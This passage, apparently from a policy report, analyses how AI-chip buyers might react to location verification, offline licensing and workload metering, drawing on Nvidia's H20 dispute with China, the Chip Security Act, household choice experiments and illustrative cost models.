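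BSA suggested a milder rule, under which foreign customers that used at least 10^26 operations would report the amount themselves and the cloud company would only check that they had reported it. USCBC, a council of American companies that do business with China, objected that cloud companies would have to know whether a purchase could lead to training a large model.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers report their own large AI models and computing clusters. The thresholds were more than 10^26 training operations for a model and at least 10^20 operations a second for a cluster, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Developers would report quarterly and include their plans for the next six months. The company in the example above, with 10,000 chips and a model trained with 10^25 operations,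 would have fallen below both thresholds and had nothing to report.

CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, wanted reports once or twice a year, a safer way to submit them than email, limits on what the bureau collected, and an exemption from public-records requests. It did not ask the bureau to drop the idea, but it thought the bureau's estimate of 333 hours of work a year per company was far too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports.

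These comments suggest that the industry objects much less to reporting a total above a high threshold than to describing how a customer trains its models. But cloud companies already know the totals from their bills, so reporting them would take little work, while they would have to get the other information from reluctant customers. Their preference may reflect the work involved as much as their customers' feelings. The prediction that customers would leave was never properly tested, because President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirements in January 2025.

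Customers who buy confidential computing are better evidence, since they choose the protection for themselves. Their software runs inside a trusted execution environment, which hides their code and data from the cloud company but not how much computing they use, since the company still has to bill them. Sales of the service therefore show that some customers want to protect the content of their work, but not how many would object to reporting their total computing use. Some customers may also buy it only because they fear hackers or have to follow data-protection rules.

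### What buyers already share

However, buyers already give their suppliers a large amount of operating data. According to Ansari, cloud companies routinely record which chips a customer uses and for how long, how the chips are connected, how much power they draw and how much network traffic they produce. Neoclouds that use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence send similar readings to Nvidia for maintenance. Rahman and Tajdari's results imply that, if the readings are frequent enough, the recipient could tell who is training a model.

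Most buyers who share data with a supplier may not much mind doing so. They may also think it a fair exchange for an accurate bill or an early warning of a failing chip. A supplier that misused the data would risk losing customers, and its contract may limit what it can do. A regulator, by contrast, offers no repairs and has no customers to lose. Buyers' willingness to share data for maintenance is therefore only weak evidence that they would accept a compulsory meter, because they chose the company that receives the data and wanted the benefit.

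### Ways to reveal less

Trusted execution environments offer the most precise protection. The developer and the regulator agree on a program that runs inside the sealed part of the chip. The program reads the private data and outputs only an answer, such as "this model took fewer than 10^26 operations". The chip signs the answer and a fingerprint of the program, so the regulator knows which program produced it.

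The regulator still has to trust the chip maker's keys, and to trust that an owner with physical access to the chip has not broken the seal. Such seals have a mixed record, and researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's version, SGX, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. The owner has to trust that the program outputs only the agreed answer. Publishing the program's code would help, although O'Gara and colleagues note that chip designers may fear exposing their own secrets. A program that can read only a few counters can also leak much less than one that can search the chip's memory.

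Coarse thresholds are simpler, but they require buyers to trust whoever sets the threshold not to lower it. Even a fixed threshold that affects only a few companies at first could soon affect many, since the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. Customers can also easily evade a threshold by splitting a run among several cloud companies and staying below it at each. To prevent that, somebody would have to add up each customer's use across all the cloud companies, and would then hold the kind of detailed record that the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

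Shavit proposes that owners keep their own records, which avoids creating a central store. But a training transcript brings together the data, the methods and the saved models, so it would be a valuable target for theft, and a court could order the owner to produce it. Developers probably keep much of this material anyway. The cluster that checks the transcript is harder to trust. The owner must believe that the cluster won't leak its secrets, and the regulator must believe that the owner hasn't rigged it. Two rival governments might struggle to agree on who should build it. The cost of running the cluster is proportional to how much of each training run it has to repeat. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

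## Do buyers tell location checks apart from kill switches and spyware?

Limits on what a feature can do won't reassure a buyer who expects the feature to change after the sale. In July 2025, China's internet regulator raised tracking and remote shutdown together when it questioned Nvidia about a chip that, according to Nvidia, had no backdoors. This is the clearest documented case of a government treating a location check and a kill switch as the same danger, though Beijing also had commercial reasons to object.

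### The H20 affair

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export restrictions. The United States began requiring export licenses for it anyway in April 2025, then relented in July. About two weeks later, on July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "vulnerabilities and backdoors".

In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC said that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to have "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. Neither point shows that the H20 contained such technology. The lawmakers had asked only for tracking, but the CAC mentioned remote shutdown alongside it. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) summarized the two as a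 single backdoor vulnerability built into the chip.

Nvidia replied that evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. The denial addressed shutdown better than tracking, since a chip could report its location without letting anyone control it.

Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned about backdoors in foreign chips and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese ones. Between that warning and the summons, the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for exploring location verification. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, points out that the summons also came days after trade talks in Stockholm, so it may have been partly a bargaining move.

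A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely fine for a company at no more than 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far worse. After the American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products, and many other companies became wary of it.

The CAC had not opened a review of Nvidia, but by August 12 officials had spent several weeks sending companies notices that advised against using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The advice was strongest for government and national security work.

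Nvidia sold no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on July 27, but the summons came four days after the quarter ended, so it can't be the reason. The next quarter is more informative. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had said it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s that quarter if "geopolitical" issues eased. TrendForce reported that it sold about $50 million worth.

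The security scare was only one possible cause of the missing orders. The US government had announced plans to take a share of the revenue but had not published the rule. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China" in Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). Nvidia's best-known loss on the H20, a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, came from the American license requirement (Game Industry Library, 2025) and predates the summons.

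### Fear of backdoors, or a wish to sell Chinese chips?

Beijing had reasons to discourage the H20 even if it believed Nvidia. Two U.S. cabinet members had said publicly that the chip was not advanced and that selling it could curb Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese skepticism about the H20 rose sharply afterwards.

The stalled sales of the more powerful H200 in 2026 suggest that industrial policy mattered a great deal. Washington eased its licensing policy in January and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then held up the imports. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers were getting licenses but deliveries remained negligible.

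The first deliveries under Chinese import licenses came in August. Each company's American license was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes Beijing's restrictions to its wish to rely less on American technology.

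Fear of spying explains Beijing's policy of keeping the chips abroad better than fear of remote shutdown does. A chip abroad is at least outside China's own networks, but someone could disable it as easily in Malaysia as in Shanghai. Keeping the chips abroad also leaves the mainland market to Chinese chip makers.

The companies seem to have been less worried than their government. They bought 48 times as much in that quarter of 2026 as in the quarter after the H20 summons. The H200 is a much better chip, so they may have had security concerns that its performance outweighed.

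China's security concerns also overlap with its industrial policy. Relying on a foreign supplier is risky even if its chips contain no backdoor, as Washington had already shown in April 2025 when it cut off new H20s without a kill switch. The CAC cited American tracking proposals as its reason to object, but the restrictions probably lasted more because China wanted domestic chips. The number of sales Nvidia lost through fear of tracking alone is unknown.

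### Nvidia draws its line at consent

Nvidia gave a fuller answer within a week of the summons in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes the post as an attempt to reassure Chinese regulators and the public. But Reber also argued against American policymakers who wanted controls in chips.

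He objected to built-in controls that could disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. He argued that such a control would be a single point of failure, because anyone who gained access to it could use it. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. As a precedent, he cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The government could obtain keys to decrypt what users sent, and researchers later found serious flaws in the design.

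Reber accepted optional software that the user controls, such as diagnostics, performance monitoring and smartphone features like "find my phone". He did not discuss location checks more directly than that.

His test concerns consent and control, and it gives very different results from a test based on how much data leaves the buyer's site:

| Feature | Can the owner refuse it or turn it off? | What leaves the site |
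|---|---|---|
| Fleet monitoring that the owner chose | Yes | Location, load, power use and errors |
| Location ping required by law | Not without breaking the rules | A signed reply and its timing |
| Offline license | No | Possibly nothing |
| Compulsory workload metering | No | Anything from a yes or no to training records |

Only the fleet monitoring passes Reber's test. A buyer who cares most about secrecy might prefer the offline license, even though it is the only one of the four designed to stop the chip.

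Nvidia now requires neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which used to be optional. This doesn't break its promise of "no kill switches", because the tool only reads data. Nvidia had apparently already been moving toward mandatory monitoring, since Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

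Reber must have meant more than consent at the time of purchase. Nvidia could say that a neocloud consents when it agrees to the terms of sale, but a buyer could consent to a kill switch in the same way. A stricter test is whether owners can change their minds later and keep using the chips normally.

According to the same announcement, NVIDIA is creating a national security team, led by a vice president for global intelligence, that will work with people in the intelligence community. The team may only help catch smugglers, but it makes the promise of "no spyware" harder for nervous foreign customers to believe.

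### Could a location check turn into something worse?

A buyer could understand exactly what a location check does and still object to it as strongly as to a kill switch. The argument has four steps:

1. Location checks, licenses and meters use the same identity keys in a chip and the same channel for updates.
2. An update could add a harsher function to a chip that had only a location check.
3. A government could order the manufacturer to issue that update.
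4. A buyer should therefore price a location check as if it were the worst feature it might become.

The features share keys that recent AI chips hold even without any governance features. Supporters of the Chip Security Act add that Nvidia already uses authenticated channels to manage fleets of chips. On this view, a buyer who fears misuse of the keys and channels should fear an ordinary Nvidia chip just as much.

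This reply works well for the keys and less well for the channels. The owner of an ordinary chip can keep it off outside networks or postpone updates for years. A compulsory check would require the chip to respond regularly, and the verifier might accept responses only from chips with approved firmware. Fleet Intelligence already checks newer chips for approved firmware. If a law made approved firmware part of the location check, an owner who refused an update would fail the check even if the chip had never moved.

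Designers could avoid this link by having the owner's own server relay the pings, which would give the verifier no way to install software.

An update could also add functions. Petrie designed his simplest licensing scheme as a firmware update for existing chips. Supporters of pings stress that they need no new hardware, which makes them cheap, but buyers can also infer from this that a chip can gain a new function after they have paid for it. Still, a monitoring program that can only read measurements can't halt a chip. Somebody would have to change that program, the driver or the firmware, and the owner might notice.

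Whether a government could order such an update depends partly on the Chip Security Act. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two phases in the original bill. Location verification would come first, and the Commerce and Defense Departments would then study further mechanisms, such as throttling a chip's performance or protecting it against tampering, and could require them within two years. The paper presents the delay as a safeguard, but a worried buyer could read it as a timetable for adding more controls.

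According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, the bill also cannot be read as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, including kill switches and geofencing (which would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area). Throttling would seem to fall under the same limit.

The Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes would only stop the Commerce Department from using this law to require one. The clause would still allow a company to add one voluntarily, or Congress to require one in another law, such as the licensing bill that Bill Foster plans.

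The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 also requires, as Rehman quotes it, that the mechanism help verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law is enacted. That would make it hard to use the Act to require workload metering or some future invention. Congress may still change the text, and Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that it could appear within days.

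The argument's last step, that buyers will price the worst version, is its weakest. Suppose a buyer would want $100 off the price of a chip to accept a location check, and $3,000 off to accept a remote off switch. She thinks a chip with the location check has a 10% chance of acquiring an off switch during its life. Compared with a chip that nobody could ever switch off, she should want a $400 discount, $100 for the check and $300 for the risk. If she priced the worst version, she would ask for $3,100, as though the off switch were certain.

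Even the $400 overstates the effect of the location check. If she thinks an ordinary Nvidia chip has a 7% chance of getting an off switch anyway, she would want $210 off that chip too, so the location check accounts for only $190 of the $400. Asking for the full $3,100 would make sense only if she were certain the off switch was coming.

### The supporters' reply, and how customers might hear it

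The Action Fund's description of the first version of a ping-based check is reassuring. The check would locate a chip to within about 50 miles, and the chip would keep running even if someone had moved it. Companies would hold the data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, so no agency would receive a live feed.

The Action Fund also rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, which are weak on technical grounds. The Clipper Chip relied on secret algorithms and special hardware, and it gave the government a way to read private messages. A location ping carries no private content, and the check could use software that the chip's owner can inspect.

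CSIS uses the Clipper Chip mainly as a warning about customers. It says that foreign companies advertised alternatives on grounds of privacy and sovereignty, and that American technology companies lost business. It doesn't say how much they lost, so we can't use the episode to estimate how much business a location check would drive away. But foreign rivals could run a similar campaign against a harmless feature, and CSIS expects suppliers in Europe and Israel to present themselves as neutral.

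According to Transformer, Nvidia also sees customers' suspicion of backdoors and their suspicion of tracking as the same problem, though this is only a seller's view of its buyers.

Like O'Gara and colleagues, the Action Fund also argues that location checks could spare whole regions from export controls. A buyer in Norway probably expects to get American chips anyway, and so has little to gain from that.

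### Assurances against a later expansion

Open-source software, such as Fleet Intelligence's program, reassures owners only if the published code is what runs on their machines. To confirm this, they would need to build the program themselves or compare it with a trusted copy. Even then, they would not have checked the chip's firmware or what Nvidia does with the data on its servers.

Outside auditors could check the firmware. Reber himself named "independent validation" as part of good security. CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to review chip-level controls before the government requires them. NIST has relevant expertise, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls. A foreign government worried about the US government would probably want its own experts to take part. Auditors would also need to check the firmware again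 after each significant update.

Legal limits are most useful for stopping officials from gradually expanding the use of location checks. Besides banning kill switches, a law could ban the use of location data for other purposes and require its deletion after a fixed time. Foreign buyers would still have to trust American courts to enforce these limits and Congress not to repeal them. A manufacturer could promise to compensate customers if it ever disabled their chips, but the contract might excuse it from paying if it had acted on a government order.

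Giving owners control over updates deals with the problem most directly. A verifier could accept replies from several firmware versions, including older ones with no known security flaws. An owner could then refuse an update that added an off switch and still pass the location check. The manufacturer could also issue security fixes separately from new functions, so that owners didn't have to accept both. But smugglers could refuse updates too, including those that made the location check harder to fake.

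These assurances might not have satisfied the CAC. It asked Nvidia for materials about the H20, and it is very hard to prove that a complicated chip has no hidden function. If Beijing mainly wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, even a perfect proof would not have changed its policy.

### When dropping the off switch doesn't help

How buyers group these features affects what a government gains by giving one up. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example wants $3,100 off a chip with both a location check and an off switch. If the government drops the off switch and she thinks there is a 10% chance it will return, she wants only $400 off. If she is sure it will return, she still wants $3,100 off, and the government has given up a means of enforcement without making the chip more attractive to her.

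Removing the location check as well might not help much with such a buyer, because she may believe that Washington can get an off switch into any American chip. The CAC came close to that position when it objected to the H20 because of what American lawmakers wanted and what Nvidia was supposedly able to build.

But China is an unusual customer because the export controls are aimed at it. In Malaysia, the reseller Richard Rudometkin was willing to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approved, so he at least did not treat it as a kill switch. For buyers who are unsure, assurances may matter more than the location check itself. The buyer in the example would gain $150 a chip from halving the 10% chance of a later off switch, but only $100 from removing the check if that chance stayed the same.

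## Which feature provokes the most resistance, and from whom?

Nobody appears to have published a survey, choice experiment or structured expert study in which chip buyers compare location checks, offline licensing and workload metering. O'Gara and colleagues come closest, discussing all three features and the worries buyers might have about each. But their work grew out of an August 2024 workshop for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy, and it contains no buyer rankings or prices. Any ranking therefore has to be inferred from the burden each feature would place on a buyer.

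### Adding up aversion

Aversion = cost of losing access + harm from disclosure + running costs − benefits

The cost of losing access has two parts. The average loss is the chance of a cutoff multiplied by the damage it would do. The tail cost is the extra amount the buyer would pay to avoid a disaster, just as people pay an insurer more than their average claim.

Harm from disclosure depends on what outsiders learn and how likely they are to use it. The burden of staff time, extra hardware and false alarms is probably small for most designs. Ansari reports that Petrie's licensing circuits would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that sealed enclosures could stop developers from repairing their own machines, and that even rare false alerts could disrupt training on thousands of chips.

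For the neocloud that rents out 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each, a 30-day stop followed by a slow recovery would cost $8,640 a chip. Suppose the chance of such a stop is 1% a year, and the company would pay three times the average loss to avoid it because a stop could bankrupt it. Suppose a meter's reports would also leak, and tenants who learned how many chips were idle would bargain the rent down by 1%. These figures, like the others in this table, are invented.

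| Cost per chip per year | Location check | Offline licensing | Workload metering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss of access | $0 | $86 | $0 |
| Tail cost | $0 | $173 | $0 |
| Disclosure | $20 | $0 | $263 |
| Running costs | $13 | $10 | $10 |
| Total before benefits | $33 | $269 | $273 |

The totals for licensing and metering are almost the same, though the tail cost makes up most of the first and disclosure most of the second. The licensing figure depends heavily on the chance of a cutoff. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, the figure would fall to $36, far below the one for metering, and if it were 1 in 5, the figure would rise to about $5,200.

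A feature's benefits can outweigh all other considerations. If a location check got the company's chips approved a month sooner, the company could collect up to $2,160 more rent per chip, many times the cost of the check. Licensing could bring an even larger benefit, since Petrie suggests it might allow sales to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude.

### The case that buyers would resist metering most

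On this view, buyers dislike metering most, licensing less and location checks least. A meter sends reports for as long as the chip is in use, while a licensing cutoff may never happen. If the annual risk of a cutoff is 1%, a buyer has a 95% chance of avoiding one over a chip's five-year life. Disclosure is also harder to undo than a cutoff, because a rival who learns a training method keeps that knowledge, while chips can restart when a late license arrives. A license also might not require the buyer to disclose anything.

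Some business surveys fit this ranking. IDC (2025), a market research company, found that protection against data requests from foreign jurisdictions had become the leading reason for European interest in "sovereign" cloud services, which are meant to keep data under local control. In Uptime Institute's *AI Training and Infrastructure Survey 2025*, 64% of organizations that trained AI on their own premises gave privacy or security as a main reason, while 44% gave performance. People who buy chips instead of renting them may therefore care more than average about secrecy.

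However, both surveys are mostly about protecting the content of data, which a total count of operations does not reveal. They are better evidence of resistance to detailed training records than to metering in general.

The argument also relies too heavily on the certainty of disclosure. The report will certainly be sent, but it might never be used to harm the buyer. Even a thousand reports may do the buyer almost no harm if nobody misuses them.

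### The case that buyers would resist licensing most

Under the rival ranking, licensing provokes the most resistance, followed by metering and then location checks. Losing a license can stop a buyer's whole business, whereas designers can limit a meter to reporting whether use has crossed a threshold. A buyer can also inspect what a meter sends today but has no way to check what a license issuer will decide in three years.

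A license issuer could require metering as a condition of renewal, so a buyer who accepts licensing also accepts some risk of having to disclose information about its workloads. Metering alone does not let a regulator stop a chip if the regulator objects to the workloads recorded.

The software company Proton surveyed European businesses about a similar fear, that the US government could cut off their access to technology services. ITPro's *US cloud 'kill switch' is as dangerous as ransomware, European businesses fear* reports that 74% were at least somewhat concerned about this, and more than half thought they couldn't last more than a day without cloud services. The DropTimes' *Proton Survey Finds 74% Concerned About Losing US Tech Access* gives the sample as 500 people each in Britain, France and Germany, all involved in decisions about technology, backup, security or continuity. Proton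 sells alternatives to American services, so it benefits from this fear. The survey also measured concern, which people express much more readily than a willingness to pay.

Both rankings put location checks last because a ping reveals only a rough location, can't stop a chip by itself, and may help the buyer get approval. The rankings differ on metering partly because the word covers such different reports. Licensing probably provokes more resistance than a meter that reports only totals, but it is much less clear how licensing compares with a meter that keeps training records.

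### What households want in return for data and control

Researchers have used choice experiments to estimate how much money would compensate people for accepting similar features in home electricity contracts. In these experiments, people choose repeatedly between contracts with different features and prices.

Richter and Pollitt (2016), in *Which Smart Electricity Service Contracts Will Consumers Accept?*, studied 1,892 electricity customers in Great Britain. Each customer made eight choices between two "smart" contracts and an ordinary one. On average, they wanted the following compensation:

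| Condition of the contract | Compensation per month |
|---|---|
| The supplier monitors electricity use and gives advice | £0.55 |
| The supplier controls appliances remotely | £1.64 |
| Third parties receive usage data | £1.00 |
| Third parties receive usage data and identifying details | £3.11 |

Customers disliked remote control three times as much as monitoring by the same supplier, but they disliked sharing identifiable data with third parties almost twice as much as remote control. Whether they object more to licensing (remote control) or metering (monitoring) therefore depends heavily on who receives the data.

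A meter that reports to a regulator looks more like the £3.11 condition, because the regulator is a third party and the chip signs its reports with its own key. But the third parties in the experiment worked in research, marketing or advertising, so some customers may have been thinking of junk mail. The remote control was also mild, since the supplier would run appliances according to the household's preferences. A supplier that could block the household from using its appliances at all would presumably have had to pay much more than £1.64.

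Richter and Pollitt also sorted the customers into four groups by their preferences. The average compensation for remote control was similar in every group, from £1.58 to £1.72. For sharing identifiable data, it ranged from £0.07 in a group of 262 people to £5.90 in a group of 278. If chip buyers differed in the same way, metering would cause more adverse selection than licensing, because it would drive away the most secretive buyers and keep the rest, while licensing would put off all kinds of buyers about equally.

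But the grouping makes aversion to control look more uniform than it was. Answers about data sharing varied most in pounds, so the groups differ mainly in those answers. Among individuals, the standard deviation was £1.26 for control and £2.92 for data sharing, but the two were closer as a share of the average compensation, at 77% and 94%.

Other experiments show that people will give up control if the offer is good enough. In *Tariff Menus to Avoid Rebound Peaks*, Ludwig and Winzer (2022) surveyed 696 Swiss consumers and estimated that 57% would probably let the supplier control some of their electricity use in return for a flat price. Another 28% would choose prices that varied by time of day and manage their own use, and 15% would avoid both.

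Liepold and Madlener, in *What Will You Accept?*, studied how 10,346 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland felt about letting electricity suppliers control devices in their homes. Compensation and the type of device mattered most, according to *Eliciting Occupants' Preferences for Direct Load Control in Residential Buildings*, an abstract of the same research. A chip buyer might similarly accept offline licensing on machines used for experiments but refuse it on machines that serve customers.

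Few studies price both data collection and supplier control. *Flexible customer willingness to pay for bundled smart home energy products* (Daziano, 2020) reports two choice experiments with 1,093 residents of upstate New York but does not compare the two.

### Businesses are not households

A company that loses the use of its chips may miss loan payments and break contracts with customers, whereas a household that loses control of its washing machine is merely inconvenienced. The risk of a rare but severe loss should therefore matter more to the company. The company may also hold other people's secrets, which makes disclosure more harmful.

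A company can employ engineers to inspect a meter, have lawyers negotiate the license terms, and spread its work across several suppliers. These steps should reduce fears that come from misunderstanding a feature, but they don't help much with the risk of a political cutoff, whose likelihood even experts can only guess.

The people who choose a company's chips also have their own interests. A manager who accepts licensing to save 3% may get little credit for the saving and most of the blame if the chips stop working. The company could therefore turn down a discount that would be good for it on average.

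For its *Cloud Report 2026* (2026), the German technology association Bitkom surveyed a representative sample of 603 companies with at least 20 employees. When choosing a cloud provider, 91% considered performance and stability essential, and 87% said the same of protection against unauthorized access by the provider. With a margin of error of 3 percentage points, these figures are too close to show whether companies care more about interruptions or disclosure.

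More of the companies wanted protection than were willing to pay for it. Bitkom asked whether they would accept certain drawbacks in a cloud service that processed their data only in Germany and shielded it from foreign access. Only 12% would accept a price 10% to 20% higher, and 58% would accept none of the drawbacks. American providers serve 71% of the companies, though only 8% would prefer an American provider.

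Still, dismissing the 12% would be a mistake. In the neocloud example, an aversion of about $270 a year comes to $1,350 over five years, a little over 3% of the price of a $40,000 chip. A buyer who would really pay 10% more to avoid foreign access has a much stronger aversion.

Attitudes are also changing. The share willing to pay 10% to 20% more was 7% a year earlier. According to Bitkom's *Deutsche Cloud* (2026), 64% of companies that use the cloud feel US government policy is forcing them to rethink their cloud strategy, up from 50%.

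### What evidence would decide between the rankings?

The most useful study would be a choice experiment with people who buy AI chips for a living. Each buyer would choose among three servers, two with different prices, speeds and governance features and a slower one with no governance features. The researchers would vary the length of the license, the number of license issuers, the detail in the meter's reports, and who receives those reports.

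If buyers wanted a bigger discount for a meter that reports only totals than for a 90-day license, that would support ranking metering as the most resisted feature. If they still wanted a large discount for licenses that lasted a year and came from several independent issuers, that would support ranking licensing first. Buyers who see all the features as a single threat would ask for roughly the same discount for each, so neither ranking would fit them.

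A survey of the largest cloud companies would reveal little because there are so few of them. Their contracts would be better evidence, especially if a seller offered the same chip with and without a feature at different prices. Second-hand chip prices could provide similar evidence about smaller buyers.

Insurance quotes would also help, because an insurer would have to price the risk of a refused renewal before offering to cover it. Records of licensing faults and leaked reports would show whether buyers' fears were realistic, though the fears affect buyers' choices either way.

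### How five buyers might react

The entries below are reasoned estimates, not measurements. They assume that the US government issues the licenses and receives the meters' reports.

| Buyer | Location check | Offline licensing | Metering, totals only | Metering, training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large American cloud company | Low | High | Low | High |
| Neocloud outside the US | Low or negative | Very high | Medium | High |
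| Foreign government program | Medium | Very high | High | Very high |
| Hospital or bank | Low or negative | Medium | Low | High |
| Frontier AI developer | Low | High | Medium | Very high |

A large cloud company could take usage totals from its bills, but to keep training records it would have to inspect customers' work, which it has promised to keep private. An American company probably has little fear of being cut off for political reasons, but a licensing fault could interrupt thousands of its customers at once.

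A neocloud outside the United States is more exposed to a cutoff, because it may have borrowed heavily to buy its chips and a foreign government would issue the licenses. A location check may be worth having if it helps the neocloud obtain chips or become an official Nvidia partner.

Foreign governments have reasons to dislike every feature, since they need their computers most in a crisis and may want to hide how much computing they do. Yet many already accept this kind of dependence. An analysis by the Future of Technology Institute, a Brussels think tank, found that most European countries rely on American cloud companies for national defense (reported in Desmarais 2026). The analysis described this as exposure to a "kill switch", but it used the term for both sanctions and American subpoenas for data, so it doesn't show whether these governments fear disclosure or a cutoff more.

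A location check could be useful to a hospital or bank. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that verifying a chip's location could help cloud customers confirm that their data stays where local law requires. In Bitkom's survey, 57% of companies considered data center location essential. A hospital would worry more about licensing if its scanners depended on the chips than if it used them for research and could rent replacements for a month.

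A frontier AI developer is the buyer most likely to resist metering more than the other two features, at least if the meter keeps training records. If it had 100,000 chips worth $3 an hour each, a 30-day cutoff would make it lose $216 million in computing and a month of progress. It could resume work afterwards, but if the records leaked and revealed its training methods, competitors could keep using them for years.

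### When location is the secret

The usual order of resistance can reverse for a secret military site. Suppose the US Air Force runs AI chips in a building whose existence is classified. An enemy could use even a location check accurate to 20 miles to decide where to point its satellites. Once the enemy had found the building, it could watch who came and went, try to tap the cables, or attack the site in a war.

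The same site might tolerate the other features better than location checks, and licensing best of all. Staff could carry licenses into the building without bringing anything out, and the Air Force would have little reason to fear a cutoff by its own government. A meter might reveal that a program was growing, but a yearly yes-or-no report on whether use had passed a high threshold would reveal very little.

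The operators of a secret site in an allied country would be harder to satisfy than those of an American one, because they would share the Americans' objection to location checks and would also depend on Washington for their licenses.

Exempting secret sites from location verification could still reveal the approximate size of the secret program. If all the other chips in a shipment answered pings, anyone with the log could count the ones that never did. To prevent this, the military would need to keep its chips out of the commercial register from the start and hide the purchase from some of the companies that normally handle it.

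## Would a minimal set of features keep low-risk buyers on governed chips?

Most buyers have no sites to hide, so a location check would probably be only a small burden to them. Whether they accept it, or more burdensome features, depends on how much better governed chips are than the alternatives available to them.

### The condition for staying

A low-risk buyer stays with governed chips as long as their advantage over the best alternative is greater than her aversion to their governance features. Expressing both as a share of the governed chip's price makes them easier to compare.

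Suppose a governed server costs $400,000 and would earn a company $500,000 over its life, a gain of $100,000 before counting any trouble the features cause. An ungoverned server from another maker costs $240,000 and would earn $300,000, a gain of $60,000. The governed server's advantage is $40,000, or 10% of its price, so the company buys it if its aversion to the features is below 10% of that price.

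The ungoverned server earns 40% less but is also 40% cheaper, so the advantage is small. Comparing chips' speeds can therefore exaggerate how hard it would be for a rival to win buyers over.

### How 100 buyers might choose

Suppose 90 low-risk buyers and 10 high-risk buyers are choosing chips. The high-risk buyers all leave governed chips, whichever features the government requires. With a location check alone, the low-risk buyers' aversion is spread evenly from 0 to 4% of the price. The top of that range rises to 12% when offline licensing is added, and to 20% when workload metering is added as well.

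If governed chips have a 10% advantage, all 90 low-risk buyers accept location verification alone, because none of them has an aversion above 4%. With offline licensing added, ten-twelfths of them have an aversion below 10%, so 75 stay on governed chips. With workload metering added as well, half have an aversion below 10%, so 45 stay.

| Features required | Low-risk buyers who stay, 10% advantage | High-risk share of those who leave | Low-risk buyers who stay, 2% advantage | High-risk share of those who leave |
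|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | 90 | 100% | 45 | 18% |
| Location check and licensing | 75 | 40% | 15 | 12% |
| All three | 45 | 18% | 9 | 11% |

A buyer's departure is much stronger evidence of bad intentions when the requirements are light. With a 10% advantage, everyone who leaves over a location check alone is high-risk, but with all three features, more than four in five of those who leave are low-risk. In this example, the two extra features drive away no more high-risk buyers, because all 10 leave over the location check alone.

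The size of governed chips' advantage over rival chips can matter more than the choice of features. If rival chips improve until the advantage is only 2%, a location check alone drives away 45 low-risk buyers, as many as all three features did when the advantage was 10%. A government that keeps its requirements light could still lose half of its low-risk buyers if a foreign company builds a better chip.

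However, this result depends on the even spread of aversion. Suppose that, with licensing added, 60 of the low-risk buyers had an aversion of 1% and the other 30, all foreign government agencies, had an aversion of 25%. Then 60 would stay whether the chip's advantage was 2% or 20%. Improving the chip would not keep any more buyers unless its advantage exceeded 25%, but changing who issues the licenses might persuade many of the agencies to stay.

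### How far ahead are American chips?

Huawei's Ascend line is the main alternative for buyers who want new chips without American governance features. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will produce about 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. That would be enough to supply about four of every 100 Nvidia buyers, if all were the same size.

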